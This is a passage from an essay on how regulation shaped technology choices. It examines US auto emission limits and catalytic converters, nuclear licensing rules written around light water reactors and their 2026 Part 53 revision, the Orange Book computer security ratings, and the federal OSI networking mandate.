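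The strictness of the 0.4-gram limit probably mattered more than its deadline in deciding which technology won. At least two paths were open for small cars in 1973, which satisfies half of David's test for whether the law picked the winner. The other half is whether later events would have undone the choice anyway. With a later deadline, more carmakers might have adopted Honda's engine, but the 0.4-gram limit was already in the statute and would probably have pushed them towards catalysts within a few years. If Congress had settled on 2 grams, as the EPA proposed in 1975, lean engines might have stayed in use much longer.

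### Late, expensive and effective

Most of the delays came from Congress and the EPA. One, in 1975, was based on a fear that converters would emit dangerous amounts of sulphates, which they never did. The hydrocarbon limit took effect with 1980 models, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit with 1981 models (Dexter's schedule has 1982), six years late. Congress had first demanded a nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams for 1976, but it didn't apply until 1994, 18 years late, under a 1990 amendment that cut the existing 1.0-gram limit by 60%.

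Emission controls eventually cost much more than the first converters. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, report an EPA estimate that cutting emissions 90% from pre-1970 levels cost $746 per vehicle. The 1994 limits added about $97.

Most privately owned cars with the engine adjustments of the late 1960s failed the standards then in force, so setting a limit did not guarantee cleaner air. Over the longer run, though, both cars and the air clearly became cleaner. Cars on American roads are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, and the air in Los Angeles had 50 times as much lead in the 1970s as it does today, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026). Rules written long after 1970 account for part of that improvement.

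### Did the law cause the innovation?

The basic ideas predated the 1970 law. Chemical firms had been working on converters since the 1950s. The British engineer Harry Ricardo had described the principle behind Honda's engine by 1922, and Soviet engineers had built a similar one in the late 1950s. Honda set up its own team in 1969. It was watching California's rules and wanted something that Toyota and Nissan didn't have.

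After 1970, carmakers began using ideas that already existed. They had three certified converters to choose from in 1964 and bought none, but in 1975 most new American cars had a converter.

Patents offer a broader test. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso counted 2,108 American patents on emission control from 1968 to 1998. The numbers rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s when the limits stopped tightening, and rose again in the 1990s. That fits the theory, but patents on car safety followed almost the same curve, so something common to the whole industry may explain part of the pattern. *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) later combined the patents with a detailed history of the regulations and concluded that both carmakers and their suppliers innovated under the rules, and that American firms led foreign ones only for a time.

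The same companies faced another technology-forcing rule in 1970, when the federal safety agency ordered automatic protection, such as air bags, for front-seat passengers by July 1973. GM sold only 10,000 cars with air bags between 1974 and 1976, then gave up, and air bags did not return in large numbers until the late 1980s. David Gerard and Lester Lave blame the rule's lack of credibility, because the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, whereas the EPA needed an act of Congress for any delay beyond the permitted year. Lee and colleagues reply that this explanation treats the technology as a black box and overlooks how well carmakers and suppliers could develop a complex system together.

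Both explanations seem partly right, and the exhaust case suggests a third. The EPA could check what carmakers told it, because other firms stood to gain by contradicting them. Engelhard contradicted them in 1972, and told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped it as a supplier in retaliation, which Chrysler denied. While Detroit was asking for more time, Honda and Volvo, both small in the American market, each proved that a limit was achievable. This evidence was especially valuable because a 1969 legal settlement had forbidden carmakers to share research on emissions. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the result as an information vacuum, which the EPA's hearings helped to fill.

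### What revision cost

The limits were easy to change, and Congress and the EPA changed them repeatedly between 1973 and 1977. But late changes hurt the companies that had prepared best. Leventhal worried that Ford, which seemed to be ahead on converters, would lose out if the EPA relaxed the limits at the last minute to rescue a slower rival. In 1973, GM had the most to lose. When Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years, GM testified that converters were ready.

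The design was much harder to revise than the limits. By the end of the 1970s, filling stations across the country sold fuel made for it, dedicated factories produced it, and two mining companies in South Africa supplied its platinum metals. Dexter was already asking whether the design's success had held back other ways of cleaning exhaust that might eventually have proved better.

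## Nuclear reactors: licensing rules written around one design

More than four in five of the world's nuclear power reactors share one basic design, the light water reactor. American licensing rules have long been written around that design, and developers of other kinds have had to ask for exemptions. The US Navy chose light water around 1950, and electric utilities ordered it in large numbers in the 1960s. The government adopted its main design rules only in 1971, too late for them to explain how light water became dominant.

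### Three kinds of reactor

A reactor splits uranium atoms. Each split releases heat and a few fast neutrons, which split further atoms more readily if a material called the moderator slows them down first. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. Engineers usually name reactors after their moderator and coolant.

| Type | Moderator | Coolant | Usual fuel | Early backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
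| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium | United States |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium | Canada |
| Gas graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide or helium | Natural uranium at first, enriched later | Britain, France |

Ordinary water is cheap and slows neutrons within a short distance, so the core can be small. But it also absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel needs a higher share of the uranium isotope that splits easily. The water must stay under high pressure because it reaches around 300°C.

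Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs far fewer neutrons than ordinary water. A reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium, but heavy water is expensive to make. A graphite reactor can also run on natural uranium. If it is cooled with gas, the gas can leave the core much hotter than water can, so the plant can turn more of its heat into electricity. However, the core is bulkier because graphite needs more room to slow neutrons down.

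### How light water got ahead

In the early 1950s nobody knew which reactor design would make the best power station. Robin Cowan reported in a 1990 study of the industry that about 100 types of reactor seemed not obviously impractical in 1955. By 1958 about 12 were still under serious consideration. Light water reactors then took nearly the whole American market and most of the world's.

Cowan's explanation begins with submarines, for which the navy needed a reactor that would fit inside a hull and that engineers could finish soon. Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's programme, backed light water for the *Nautilus*, which first went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The navy tried liquid sodium coolant in a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, but soon replaced that reactor with a light water one. Power stations on land had much less need for a compact reactor than submarines did.

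The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and in Cowan's account this made it important to develop reactors quickly on land as well. American officials came to see civilian nuclear power as part of the Cold War, because whichever side had working power stations could offer the technology to other countries. Thanks to the navy, light water was the design closest to being ready. The government assigned Rickover's group to build a civilian station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and the group adapted a reactor it had planned for an aircraft carrier. The station began producing electricity in December 1957.

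The third part of the explanation is learning by use. Operators discover a reactor's faults by running it, so each plant makes the next one of the same type a safer purchase. This is a form of the increasing returns in Arthur's model. General Electric and Westinghouse sped this up by selling at a loss. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, at a fixed price, and the two companies then sold about a dozen on similar terms. In 1966 and 1967 utilities ordered about 50 reactors, nearly all of them light water. Cowan concludes that light water was entrenched by the time other designs were ready for the market.

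Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the owner of a better but less developed design could rescue it by selling below cost at first. In the reactor industry, the companies that could afford this sold the design that already led.

### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan suspected that light water reactors were inferior. Canada's heavy water reactors had good operating records, partly because operators can refuel them without shutting them down. Some engineers also thought that gas-cooled reactors would have been better than light water if they had received the same development effort. But Cowan acknowledged that nobody can prove light water inferior. It had received far more money and practice than its rivals, so comparing existing reactors doesn't show how good each design could have become.

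The rival designs also have a mixed record. The British state supported gas-graphite reactors for decades, but Dungeness B, an advanced gas-cooled station begun in 1965, produced no electricity until 1983. The one sizeable gas-cooled plant in the United States, Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, broke down so often that its owner closed it in 1989 after about ten years of commercial service.

Learning by use is also open to question. The cost of building American light water plants rose steeply in the 1970s even as the industry gained experience with them, so experience did not guarantee cheaper plants. The industry may still have been learning, because stricter safety requirements and longer construction times explain part of the increase.

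Cowan's case also fails Liebowitz and Margolis's strictest test, because it doesn't show that buyers could have had a better reactor at an acceptable cost. But Cowan does establish that, whichever design was best, light water's lead came largely from a military decision made for reasons that had little to do with cheap electricity.

### Rules modelled on the winner

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued its licensing regulation, Part 50, in 1956. The original text dealt mostly with how to apply for a licence, so it was a weaker early control than it appears. The commission's staff judged the safety of each design case by case.

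As orders increased, the staff and the industry wanted a common standard. The commission published draft design criteria in 1965 and 1967, then added the final General Design Criteria to Part 50 in February 1971. By then utilities had ordered roughly a hundred light water reactors. According to their introduction, the criteria were minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those that already had construction permits, and guidance for other types of reactor.

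So the commission based its rules on what made the leading design, the light-water reactor, safe. This was a sensible way to regulate the plants that utilities were building, but it tied the rules to that design's particular hazards. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 to take over the regulatory work, and later rules built on the existing ones. In 2012 the NRC told Congress that its safety philosophy suited every technology but that its specific requirements "clearly focus on the current fleet". The NRC repeats this passage in *Part 53*, a guide to its newest licensing rules.

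### Where the rules fit badly

Emergency cooling is an example. In a light water reactor, metal tubes hold the uranium fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the pressurised water escapes as steam, and the tubes can overheat and react with the remaining steam. Criterion 35 therefore requires a system to supply abundant emergency cooling and keep the reaction between metal and water negligible.

World Nuclear News' *Saltfoss targets US licensing for floating power plant* (2026) describes a reactor with quite different hazards, which the Danish company Saltfoss is developing. Its fuel is a molten salt at close to atmospheric pressure. In an emergency, the salt drains away by gravity, without an operator or outside power, and solidifies below about 500°C, trapping radioactive material. Saltfoss would still have to show that the reactor can get rid of its heat. But the reactor has no metal fuel tubes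 to protect, so half of criterion 35 is irrelevant to it.

Containment raises a similar problem. Criterion 16 requires an essentially leaktight barrier around the reactor. In most light water plants, that barrier is a building strong enough to withstand the steam from a broken pipe. Designers of some gas-cooled reactors would rather rely on ceramic coatings around each tiny particle of fuel, backed by other barriers.

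Because the criteria are only guidance for other reactors, a developer doesn't need a formal exemption from either one, but it has to write its own substitutes and persuade the NRC to accept them. The NRC published advice on how to do this in 2018, 47 years after the Atomic Energy Commission adopted criteria that light water applicants could follow.

Reactor developers may need formal exemptions from other parts of the regulations. Some companies want to load fuel into small reactors at a factory and ship them to customers. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* (2026) explains that the older rules made this difficult because the agency has historically treated a reactor as operating from the moment its fuel is loaded. A factory would therefore have needed a licence to build and operate a power plant as well as a manufacturing licence, and would probably have sought exemptions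 from much of the operating rules.

The NRC also expected each developer to request about ten exemptions from the fitness-for-duty rules alone, which cover matters such as drug testing, because smaller plants have fewer workers and larger safety margins. These requests have more to do with a plant's size than with its coolant. The older rules assumed a *large* light water reactor, so they could fit a small one badly too.

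### Did the rules create the dominance or deepen it?

The American criteria can't have created the dominance of light water reactors, since utilities had already chosen them. Light water also became the dominant design in countries where the criteria didn't apply. France abandoned its own gas graphite reactors for light water in 1969, two years before the criteria appeared. Nor did the criteria immediately keep other designs out of the American market. In the early 1970s, General Atomic won orders for several large gas-cooled reactors. Its customers cancelled them all in the middle of the decade, when demand for electricity was slowing and utilities were cancelling light water reactors as well.

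There is better evidence that licensing later made it harder for other designs to compete with light water reactors. In 2005 the Virginia utility Dominion was planning to seek a license for a new plant with federal support. It had picked a Canadian design moderated by heavy water, but switched to a General Electric light water reactor because the Canadian design's review was likely to take longer.

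The text of the rules was only part of Dominion's problem. NRC staff had worked almost entirely on light water reactors throughout their careers, so they would have taken longer to review an unfamiliar design under any rules. Regulators, like operators, learn through practice, and each application had added to the staff's experience with light water. Rewriting the regulations would not have given them comparable experience with heavy water.

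In March 2026, the NRC issued its first construction permit for a commercial power reactor that was not a light-water design, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*. The permit allows TerraPower to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC had not accepted an application for such a reactor in more than 40 years. For about three of those decades, American utilities ordered no new reactors of any kind, so the gap is weaker evidence against the rules than it may seem. The Atomic Energy Commission had also licensed a few reactors of other types before the NRC existed, including Fort St. Vrain.

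### Rewriting the rules

The NRC began exploring rules for any type of reactor in 2006. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of January 2019 required it to finish them by the end of 2027. The final rule, usually called Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, 55 years after the General Design Criteria. It was published as *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (NRC, 2026). The NRC describes it as the first major update to reactor licensing standards since 1956 and promises that applicants who use it will no longer need exemptions from requirements based on light-water reactors.

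Part 53 moves reactor licensing from a design standard towards a performance standard. Applicants identify what could go wrong with their own design, estimate how likely each sequence of failures is and how much harm it would do, and propose features that keep the risk within the NRC's limits. They usually make these estimates with a probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident from the chances that individual parts will fail.

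Under the older criteria, important safety systems must still work if any single component fails, however unlikely or unimportant that failure is. Part 53 drops this single failure criterion and relies instead on the overall assessment of risk. It also accepts "functional containment", which can be one barrier or several that together limit the release of radioactive material. A manufacturer can load fuel at a factory if the reactor has features that prevent a chain reaction until it reaches its site.

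Companies can still apply under Part 50 or under Part 52, a 1989 alternative that allows a single licence for construction and operation. Keeping these older routes spares light water developers the cost of switching, but the NRC now has to maintain several sets of rules.

Part 53 can treat reactor designs equally, but showing that a design meets a performance standard still requires data, and light water reactors have more of it. The industry has thousands of reactor-years of records on how often their pumps, valves and pipes fail. A developer of molten salt reactors has far fewer records and may have to use experiments, wider safety margins or cautious assumptions instead.

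### What the repair is worth

The NRC estimates that Part 53 will save industry and the agency a net $152 million to $203 million over 66 years, in 2024 dollars. The agency discounted future savings at 7% a year to get the lower figure and at 3% to get the higher one. Industry gets most of the benefit. At the 7% rate, the agency expects savings of $168 million and costs of about $17 million. It ran the calculation 10,000 times with different assumptions, and the net savings ranged from about $100 million to $232 million.

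The NRC's estimate does not measure what light water rules have cost other designs. The agency left out many exemptions that developers would otherwise have requested, because it couldn't predict how many there would be. It assumed that very small reactors would use a separate rule, and counted only applications it expected by 2031. It treated its own cost of writing Part 53 as already spent. It did not try to value reactors that companies might have built in earlier decades under different rules.

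But some of the savings have little to do with reactor type. Protecting fewer digital systems from cyberattack saves about $30 million at the 7% rate, and less frequent fitness-for-duty training saves another $11 million. By comparison, sparing each developer ten or so fitness-for-duty exemption requests saves industry and the agency less than $4 million combined. The total therefore includes savings from loosening the rules generally as well as from removing their bias towards light-water reactors.

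The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* cites a 2023 draft that estimated savings of $53.6 million to $68.2 million for a single applicant. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors Proposed Rule* lowered that estimate to between $28.1 million and $34.5 million. The final analysis covers several expected applicants, so its larger total doesn't mean the agency expected each one to save more.

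Even the NRC's final estimate of savings for the whole industry over 66 years is modest next to the cost of developing a new reactor. The Department of Energy planned to invest $3.2 billion in TerraPower's project and one other, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. The estimated savings are about 5 or 6% of that.

Time may matter more to developers than these sums. The American Nuclear Society reports that an NRC official expects Part 53 to bring approvals within 18 months and cut application costs by half or more. But TerraPower has shown that a determined company can get through the older process fairly quickly. It applied for its construction permit under Part 50 in March 2024, after years of preparatory talks. The NRC accepted the application that May and finished the safety review 19 months later, in December 2025. The two timings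 aren't strictly comparable, because TerraPower still needs permission to operate the plant, but the older rules were evidently less of a barrier by then than their wording suggests.

### Critics and early users

Developers complained during drafting that Part 53 was becoming longer and in places more demanding than the rules it was meant to improve on. The NRC then dropped several pieces, including a more prescriptive alternative called Framework B, a set of comprehensive risk measures and a requirement for a facility safety programme. It later removed a separate assessment of what would happen if a large aircraft hit the plant.

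Other critics worry that the agency is giving up too much. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has long argued that many of the new designs lack the operating experience to justify weaker protections, such as omitting a conventional containment building. Part 53 also allows developers to propose sites in more densely populated areas if they weigh the risks to society against the benefits. The NRC expects plants licensed under the new rules to be at least as safe as those licensed under the older ones, but it will have little operating evidence either way until companies build some.

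In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations to speed up licensing. The NRC is now trying both to accommodate designs such as molten salt reactors and to loosen its rules. Either change could be made without the other, but because the NRC is pursuing them together, if applications increase, the increase alone won't show which change caused it.

As of early November 2026, nobody seems to have obtained a reactor licence under Part 53. Saltfoss told World Nuclear News that it expected to be the first advanced reactor developer to get one. It had only just told the NRC that it wanted to begin talks, and it intended to submit a plan for them in early 2027.

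The NRC's licensing rules are still changing. In May 2026 it proposed Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similar risks. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls this possibly the agency's most consequential overhaul in a generation. In October the NRC amended Part 53 to let developers rely on safety demonstrations from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has already authorised. This could again give designs with military experience a head start in the civilian market.

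## Secure computers: government ratings that the market passed over

In the 1980s the Defense Department tried to use its buying power to get computer makers to build more secure machines. This was a deliberate effort, whereas the US Navy's choice of submarine reactor had influenced the civilian market mostly as a side effect. The department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover, came out in August 1983 and became a formal department standard in December 1985. Companies submitted products, government evaluators rated them from D up to A1, and the department expected agencies to buy the rated ones. Large shared computers were common at the time, but networked personal computers were not yet in mass use.

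### Secrets on a shared machine

Defence agencies once protected secret data by locking the whole computer in a vault. That stopped working in the 1960s with time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. The air force's transport command, for example, occasionally flew secret missions and wanted to plan them on a computer that people without security clearance also used. A task force under the computer scientist Willis Ware reported in 1970 that nobody could do this safely with existing technology, according to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

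The simplest safeguard is discretionary control, which lets users decide who may open their files. But suppose an officer with access to secret files runs a program that somebody has tampered with. The program has all the officer's permissions, so it can copy a secret file to a place where anyone can read it. Mandatory controls are meant to stop this by giving every user and file a secrecy level and enforcing two rules that users can't override. A program can't read anything above its user's level, and it can't write secret material where people at a lower level could read it.

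The software that enforces these rules has to be trustworthy itself. In 1972 an air force panel proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt to reach information, protects itself from tampering, and is small enough for engineers to analyse completely. A security kernel is a core of software that implements a reference monitor.

The military first paid contractors to build such systems. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the strategy so that commercial companies would build the products and the government would publish criteria and evaluate the results. In 1981 the Defense Department set up a Computer Security Center for this purpose inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government.

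### From D to A1

Each rating included the requirements of the ones below it. The last column of the table gives Lipner's count of completed evaluations, which includes repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Rating | Main requirements added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | – |
| C1 | Users can keep others out of their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, a record of security-related actions, no access to other people's leftover data | 32 |
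| B1 | Secrecy labels and mandatory controls | 28 |
| B2 | Mandatory controls across the whole system, a formal model of the security rules, a search for covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | A small, tamperproof core that checks every access | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design follows the model | 4 |

A covert channel is a way of leaking information without opening a forbidden file. For example, a program with access to secrets could fill and empty the disk in a pattern while another program measured the free space.

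A1 required the same features as B3, but engineers also had to describe the design in a formal mathematical language and prove that it was consistent with the security model. They didn't have to prove that the finished code matched the design. An early draft included a higher rating, A2, that would have required this, but the Center dropped A2 because nobody could yet produce such a proof for a practical system.

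Even the proof of a system's design was only as good as the security model it relied on. The usual model came from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who had proved a "Basic Security Theorem" about it. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* showed that the same theorem holds for obviously insecure models.

The higher ratings came close to being a design standard. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Marvin Schaefer, then the Center's chief scientist, recalls that the first draft avoided explicitly requiring a security kernel because the idea was controversial. But the drafters clearly intended a B3 system to have one.

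The rules were also written for a single machine whose core could identify every user. KVM/370, which the first draft named as a likely A1 system, divided an IBM mainframe into separate virtual machines, each of which several people could share. Its kernel could not identify which person inside a virtual machine was opening a file, so the system failed requirements that began at C1 and C2. Schaefer writes that it would have been rated D under the final rules.

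The ratings suited networked computers even less well. In 1991 the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* reported that none of the Center's ratings covered network software. Connecting a rated computer to a network could therefore void its rating. Microsoft's Windows NT later earned a C2 rating, but as of 1996 the rating applied only to machines that had no network connection and whose floppy drives were disabled.

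### Ratings for purchasing officers

The drafters considered letting companies choose features and levels of assurance (evidence that the features work) from separate lists. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, argued for a single scale. He said purchasing officers knew how to write specifications but not how to compare competing security designs. With a single scale, they could ask for "B2 or higher" and consult the Center's Evaluated Products List.

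The Center expected companies to start at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build new systems for B2 and above as demand grew. Its staff described B1 as mandatory control with "training wheels". But by 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had been rated B2 or higher. They were Multics, a time-sharing system that predated the Orange Book, and SCOMP, a Honeywell system that had a security kernel and was the first to reach A1.

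By then the government had turned its attention to C2. In July 1987 a federal committee, NTISSC, issued its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, which gave federal agencies and their contractors five years to provide C2-level protection, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy covered any system that held classified or sensitive information and had users with different permissions. An agency could exempt a system if the change would be too expensive, technically unsound or too disruptive, as long as it explained why in writing.

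Lipner thinks this campaign worked, partly because most companies had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, which left government customers little else to buy. But it worked slowly. The Center completed 30 evaluations at all levels by the end of 1992 and 46 in the next six years. The busiest year was 1994, two years after the deadline.

### Waiting for a rating

Evaluators and companies often disagreed about what the criteria meant. The first draft had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as an example of C2, but the Center removed all such examples before publication, leaving evaluators with only the text. In 1984 RACF received the only C1 rating ever awarded. Lipner recalls that RACF didn't stop new files from containing data left over from deleted ones, while Schaefer blames an option to turn off the record of users' actions. Both say IBM was worried about slowing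 the computer down.

The Orange Book was hard to apply consistently. When evaluators asked its drafters what a phrase meant, the drafters often disagreed with one another. The Center started issuing formal interpretations, which took weeks to years and tended to add requirements. Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the book asked for little documentation at those levels. Companies hired people to write documents that their developers didn't use.

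By the mid-1990s the programme had become more predictable. *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, written by staff of TPEP, the NSA's evaluation programme, estimated that a C2 or B1 evaluation took about a year once a product had passed a preliminary review, and that higher ratings took longer. The staff recommended holding that review about eight months before a product went on sale, so even on schedule the rating would arrive about four months after the product. According to Schaefer, a newly rated version was several maintenance releases behind the one on sale. The Center responded with a scheme that let companies analyse the security of their own updates, but during Schaefer's time there it couldn't agree on how to extend this to B2 and above.

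The NSA charged nothing for an evaluation, but companies paid for travel, documentation, staff time and any changes to the product. These costs were hard to recover at the highest ratings. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and never broke even on it. When it planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. Honeywell gave up the formal proofs and aimed for B3.

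Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) never brought its A1 candidate, a security kernel for its VAX computers, to market. It conceived the kernel in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and began full trials with outside users in late 1989. By then the VAX model it ran on was old and slow. To save time, DEC had left out support for Ethernet, the common way of connecting computers in an office. Customers were also moving from shared machines to individual workstations. Lipner, the manager who cancelled the project in 1990, has always said he did so because the market was too small.

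### Why so few companies aimed higher

The slow and overcautious evaluations, which Schaefer blames for driving companies away, certainly did harm, but they can't be the whole explanation. Companies went through the same process 60 times for C2 and B1 ratings, and DEC spent most of its eight years building the system rather than waiting for evaluators.

A better explanation is that few customers outside the military had a use for what the higher ratings offered. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to their records than about keeping secrets at several levels of classification. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson published a security model based on commercial practice. According to the National Research Council, a computer built to that model might not have qualified for an Orange Book rating, and if it had, its extra protection against improper changes would have earned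 it no credit.

Mandatory controls could frustrate military users too. In the late 1960s the Pentagon used ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that gave each new file the highest secrecy level of anything its author had opened in that session. Schaefer, who worked on it, remembers people closing files they had just written and being unable to reopen them. According to Lipner, a system based on Bell and LaPadula's model proved almost unusable in a later navy experiment with secure messaging. So there was evidence of the problem years before the Orange Book. Some military buyers got labelled systems that suited them better. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote its own criteria for workstations, which required at least B1-level assurance as well as windows and the ability to cut and paste between them, and the NSA rated some of these products B1.

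Ordinary customers often disliked restrictions of any kind. The Orange Book had encouraged several projects to make Unix more secure, an operating system that had spread partly because of its openness, but the National Academies observed that "many customers still choose freedom over safety". Companies also expected high development costs and a small market, and saw secure products as a risk.

The government was an inconsistent customer. When the air force asked for a B2 system, a purchasing officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive because only Multics met it. Other military customers asked for A1 when B1 would have been enough, and at least one contract specified A2, a rating that didn't exist. Schaefer couldn't persuade the Center's director or most of its office heads to use rated products. The State Department also shrank an already small market by restricting exports of B3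 and A1 operating systems, even to close allies.

Stricter government purchasing rules might have kept a few more high-rated products on the market, but probably wouldn't have changed the wider market. The 1987 policy required only C2, which companies could often reach by modifying an existing product, whereas B2 and above usually meant designing a new one. In Arthur's model, a compliance cost on one design affects every sale, but the Orange Book's requirements applied only to government purchases. Lipner concludes that the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products. Similarly, a federal mandate to buy networking products built to the OSI standards failed to stop the rival internet protocols.

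### What survived

The features that C2 required, including individual logins, file permissions and records of what users do, are now standard in ordinary operating systems. Lipner counts this as the Orange Book's best claim to success, but leaves open whether companies would have added the features anyway. It seems likely that they would have added at least some, since Multics had many of these protections before the book existed and any office sharing a computer has reason to keep users' files apart.

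Security kernels with formal proofs did not become common. Richard Smith worked on a high-assurance product that shipped without completing its A1 evaluation, and its software was hard to move to newer hardware. In his talk *TCSEC* (2013), Smith said that the NSA abandoned formal assurance and turned to SELinux, which adds mandatory controls to the widely used Linux operating system. In 2015 Lipner thought that few people used such controls outside specialised national security work, but they had reached a mass market in 2014, when Android phones began enforcing SELinux throughout the system. Android is an ordinary operating system, however, and it uses SELinux for a different purpose, mainly to confine apps and system programs so that a compromised one can do less damage.

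The Orange Book was hard to revise. After August 1983 the Center's managers refused to reopen the text, because they needed the rest of the Defense Department to accept it as a standard. Schaefer describes having to defend criteria that the staff already knew were flawed. The Center published separate interpretations for networks and databases, over the objections of colleagues who thought too little was known about securing either. By 1991 companies had invested so much in meeting the criteria that the National Research Council advised extending them rather than starting again.

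Pressure to replace the ratings came largely from abroad. The Center evaluated only American companies' products, so other countries set up their own schemes, and companies selling internationally faced two evaluations. In 1990, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published a joint draft scheme that rated features and assurance separately. The Common Criteria, an international standard first issued in 1996, took a similar approach and by the end of the decade was replacing both the European scheme and the Orange Book. It is easier to adapt because buyers can write a "protection profile" that sets requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall. But Schaefer complains that buyers now face a mass of slightly different profiles that even experts struggle to compare.

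More flexible criteria did not settle what a rating proved. In the late 1990s independent researchers began finding flaws in commercial software, and products that had passed evaluation fared no better than others. Weissman and Levin examined a dozen security products being developed in the mid-2000s that appeared to satisfy the government's purchasing rule. Every one needed extra, untrusted code to work in its intended setting, so the complete systems were uncertified. The countries using the Common Criteria eventually decided that detailed examinations of a product's design weren't worth the effort, and moved towards testing specific features. In 2014 the American scheme stopped evaluating general-purpose operating systems as a whole, the task the Defense Department had written the Orange Book for.

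## The internet: a planned standard that lost and security that came late

In August 1990 the US government began requiring federal agencies to buy networking products built to Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), an international standard that committees had designed largely before anyone had working products. The government dropped the requirement in 1995. By then a rival set of rules called TCP/IP, which still runs the internet, had become the usual way to connect networks. TCP/IP came with few protections against impersonating a network or website, and engineers have been adding them ever since.

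### Seven layers and a committee

In the 1970s each big computer maker sold its own kind of network, and few of these networks could exchange data with one another. In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry proposed a common standard, partly to open markets that IBM and the telephone monopolies dominated. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gave the job to a committee led by Charles Bachman, an American database expert. *OSI*, a history by Andrew Russell in IEEE Spectrum, describes what followed.

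Bachman started by dividing the work of a network into seven layers. The first covers cables and signals. The second moves data across a single link, and the third moves it across several networks. The fourth makes sure the data arrives complete, the fifth manages a session between two machines, the sixth translates between data formats, and the seventh contains applications such as email. Each layer relies on the one below, so a company can replace its cables without rewriting its email program. Different committees could also work on different layers.

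The committees struggled to agree. Computer engineers wanted to break each message into packets and send every packet independently, while telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first, as in a phone call. OSI included options for both, and its fourth layer alone came in five versions. Maathuis and Smit's *The Battle Between Standards* quotes a 1987 trade magazine's estimate that fully testing one product for that layer would take 100 million scenarios.

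Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design for TCP/IP in 1974, and the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid contractors to develop it. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries packets from one network to another, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) checks that they have all arrived. ARPA also subsidised a version for Unix, which many universities used. On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its own network, so every site had to switch to TCP/IP or lose its normal connection. In 1985 the National Science Foundation required TCP/IP at any university whose internet connection it funded.

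The American government issued mandates for both designs. The TCP/IP mandates applied to small research networks that the government funded, and working software already existed.

### A mandate with room to ignore it

OSI nevertheless looked likely to become the dominant standard in the mid-1980s. Its seven-layer model became an international standard in 1984, European governments backed it, and in 1985 the National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move from TCP/IP to OSI. In 1988 the Commerce Department issued the mandate that took effect in 1990.

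The revised *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), required agencies to include OSI when they bought networking products, but let them buy other protocols too. The head of an agency could also waive the rule if it would harm the agency's work or cost too much. An agency could therefore comply by buying OSI and keep using TCP/IP.

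In January 1994, Bradner observed in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* that federal use of TCP/IP had kept growing despite the GOSIP mandate. That May, a panel of nine federal agency employees concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs, according to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994). The panel recommended that agencies choose for themselves, considering cost, existing equipment and what was on the market. A year later, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) announced the end of the requirement.

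Agencies lost little when the mandate was revised, since they could keep whatever they had. The companies and governments that had spent a decade developing OSI bore most of the loss.

### Why OSI failed

David Clark, the MIT computer scientist who co-wrote the 1987 model of commercial security, has a theory about when to write a standard. Andrew Tanenbaum's networking textbook explains it in a passage reprinted as *A Critique of the OSI Model and Protocols* (2014). A new subject attracts a burst of research, which dies down, and later a burst of investment when companies discover it. Clark thinks people should write the standard between the two, once they understand the subject well enough but before companies have committed themselves to other designs and will ignore it. If the gap is short, the people writing the standard get crushed between the two bursts, which Clark calls elephants.

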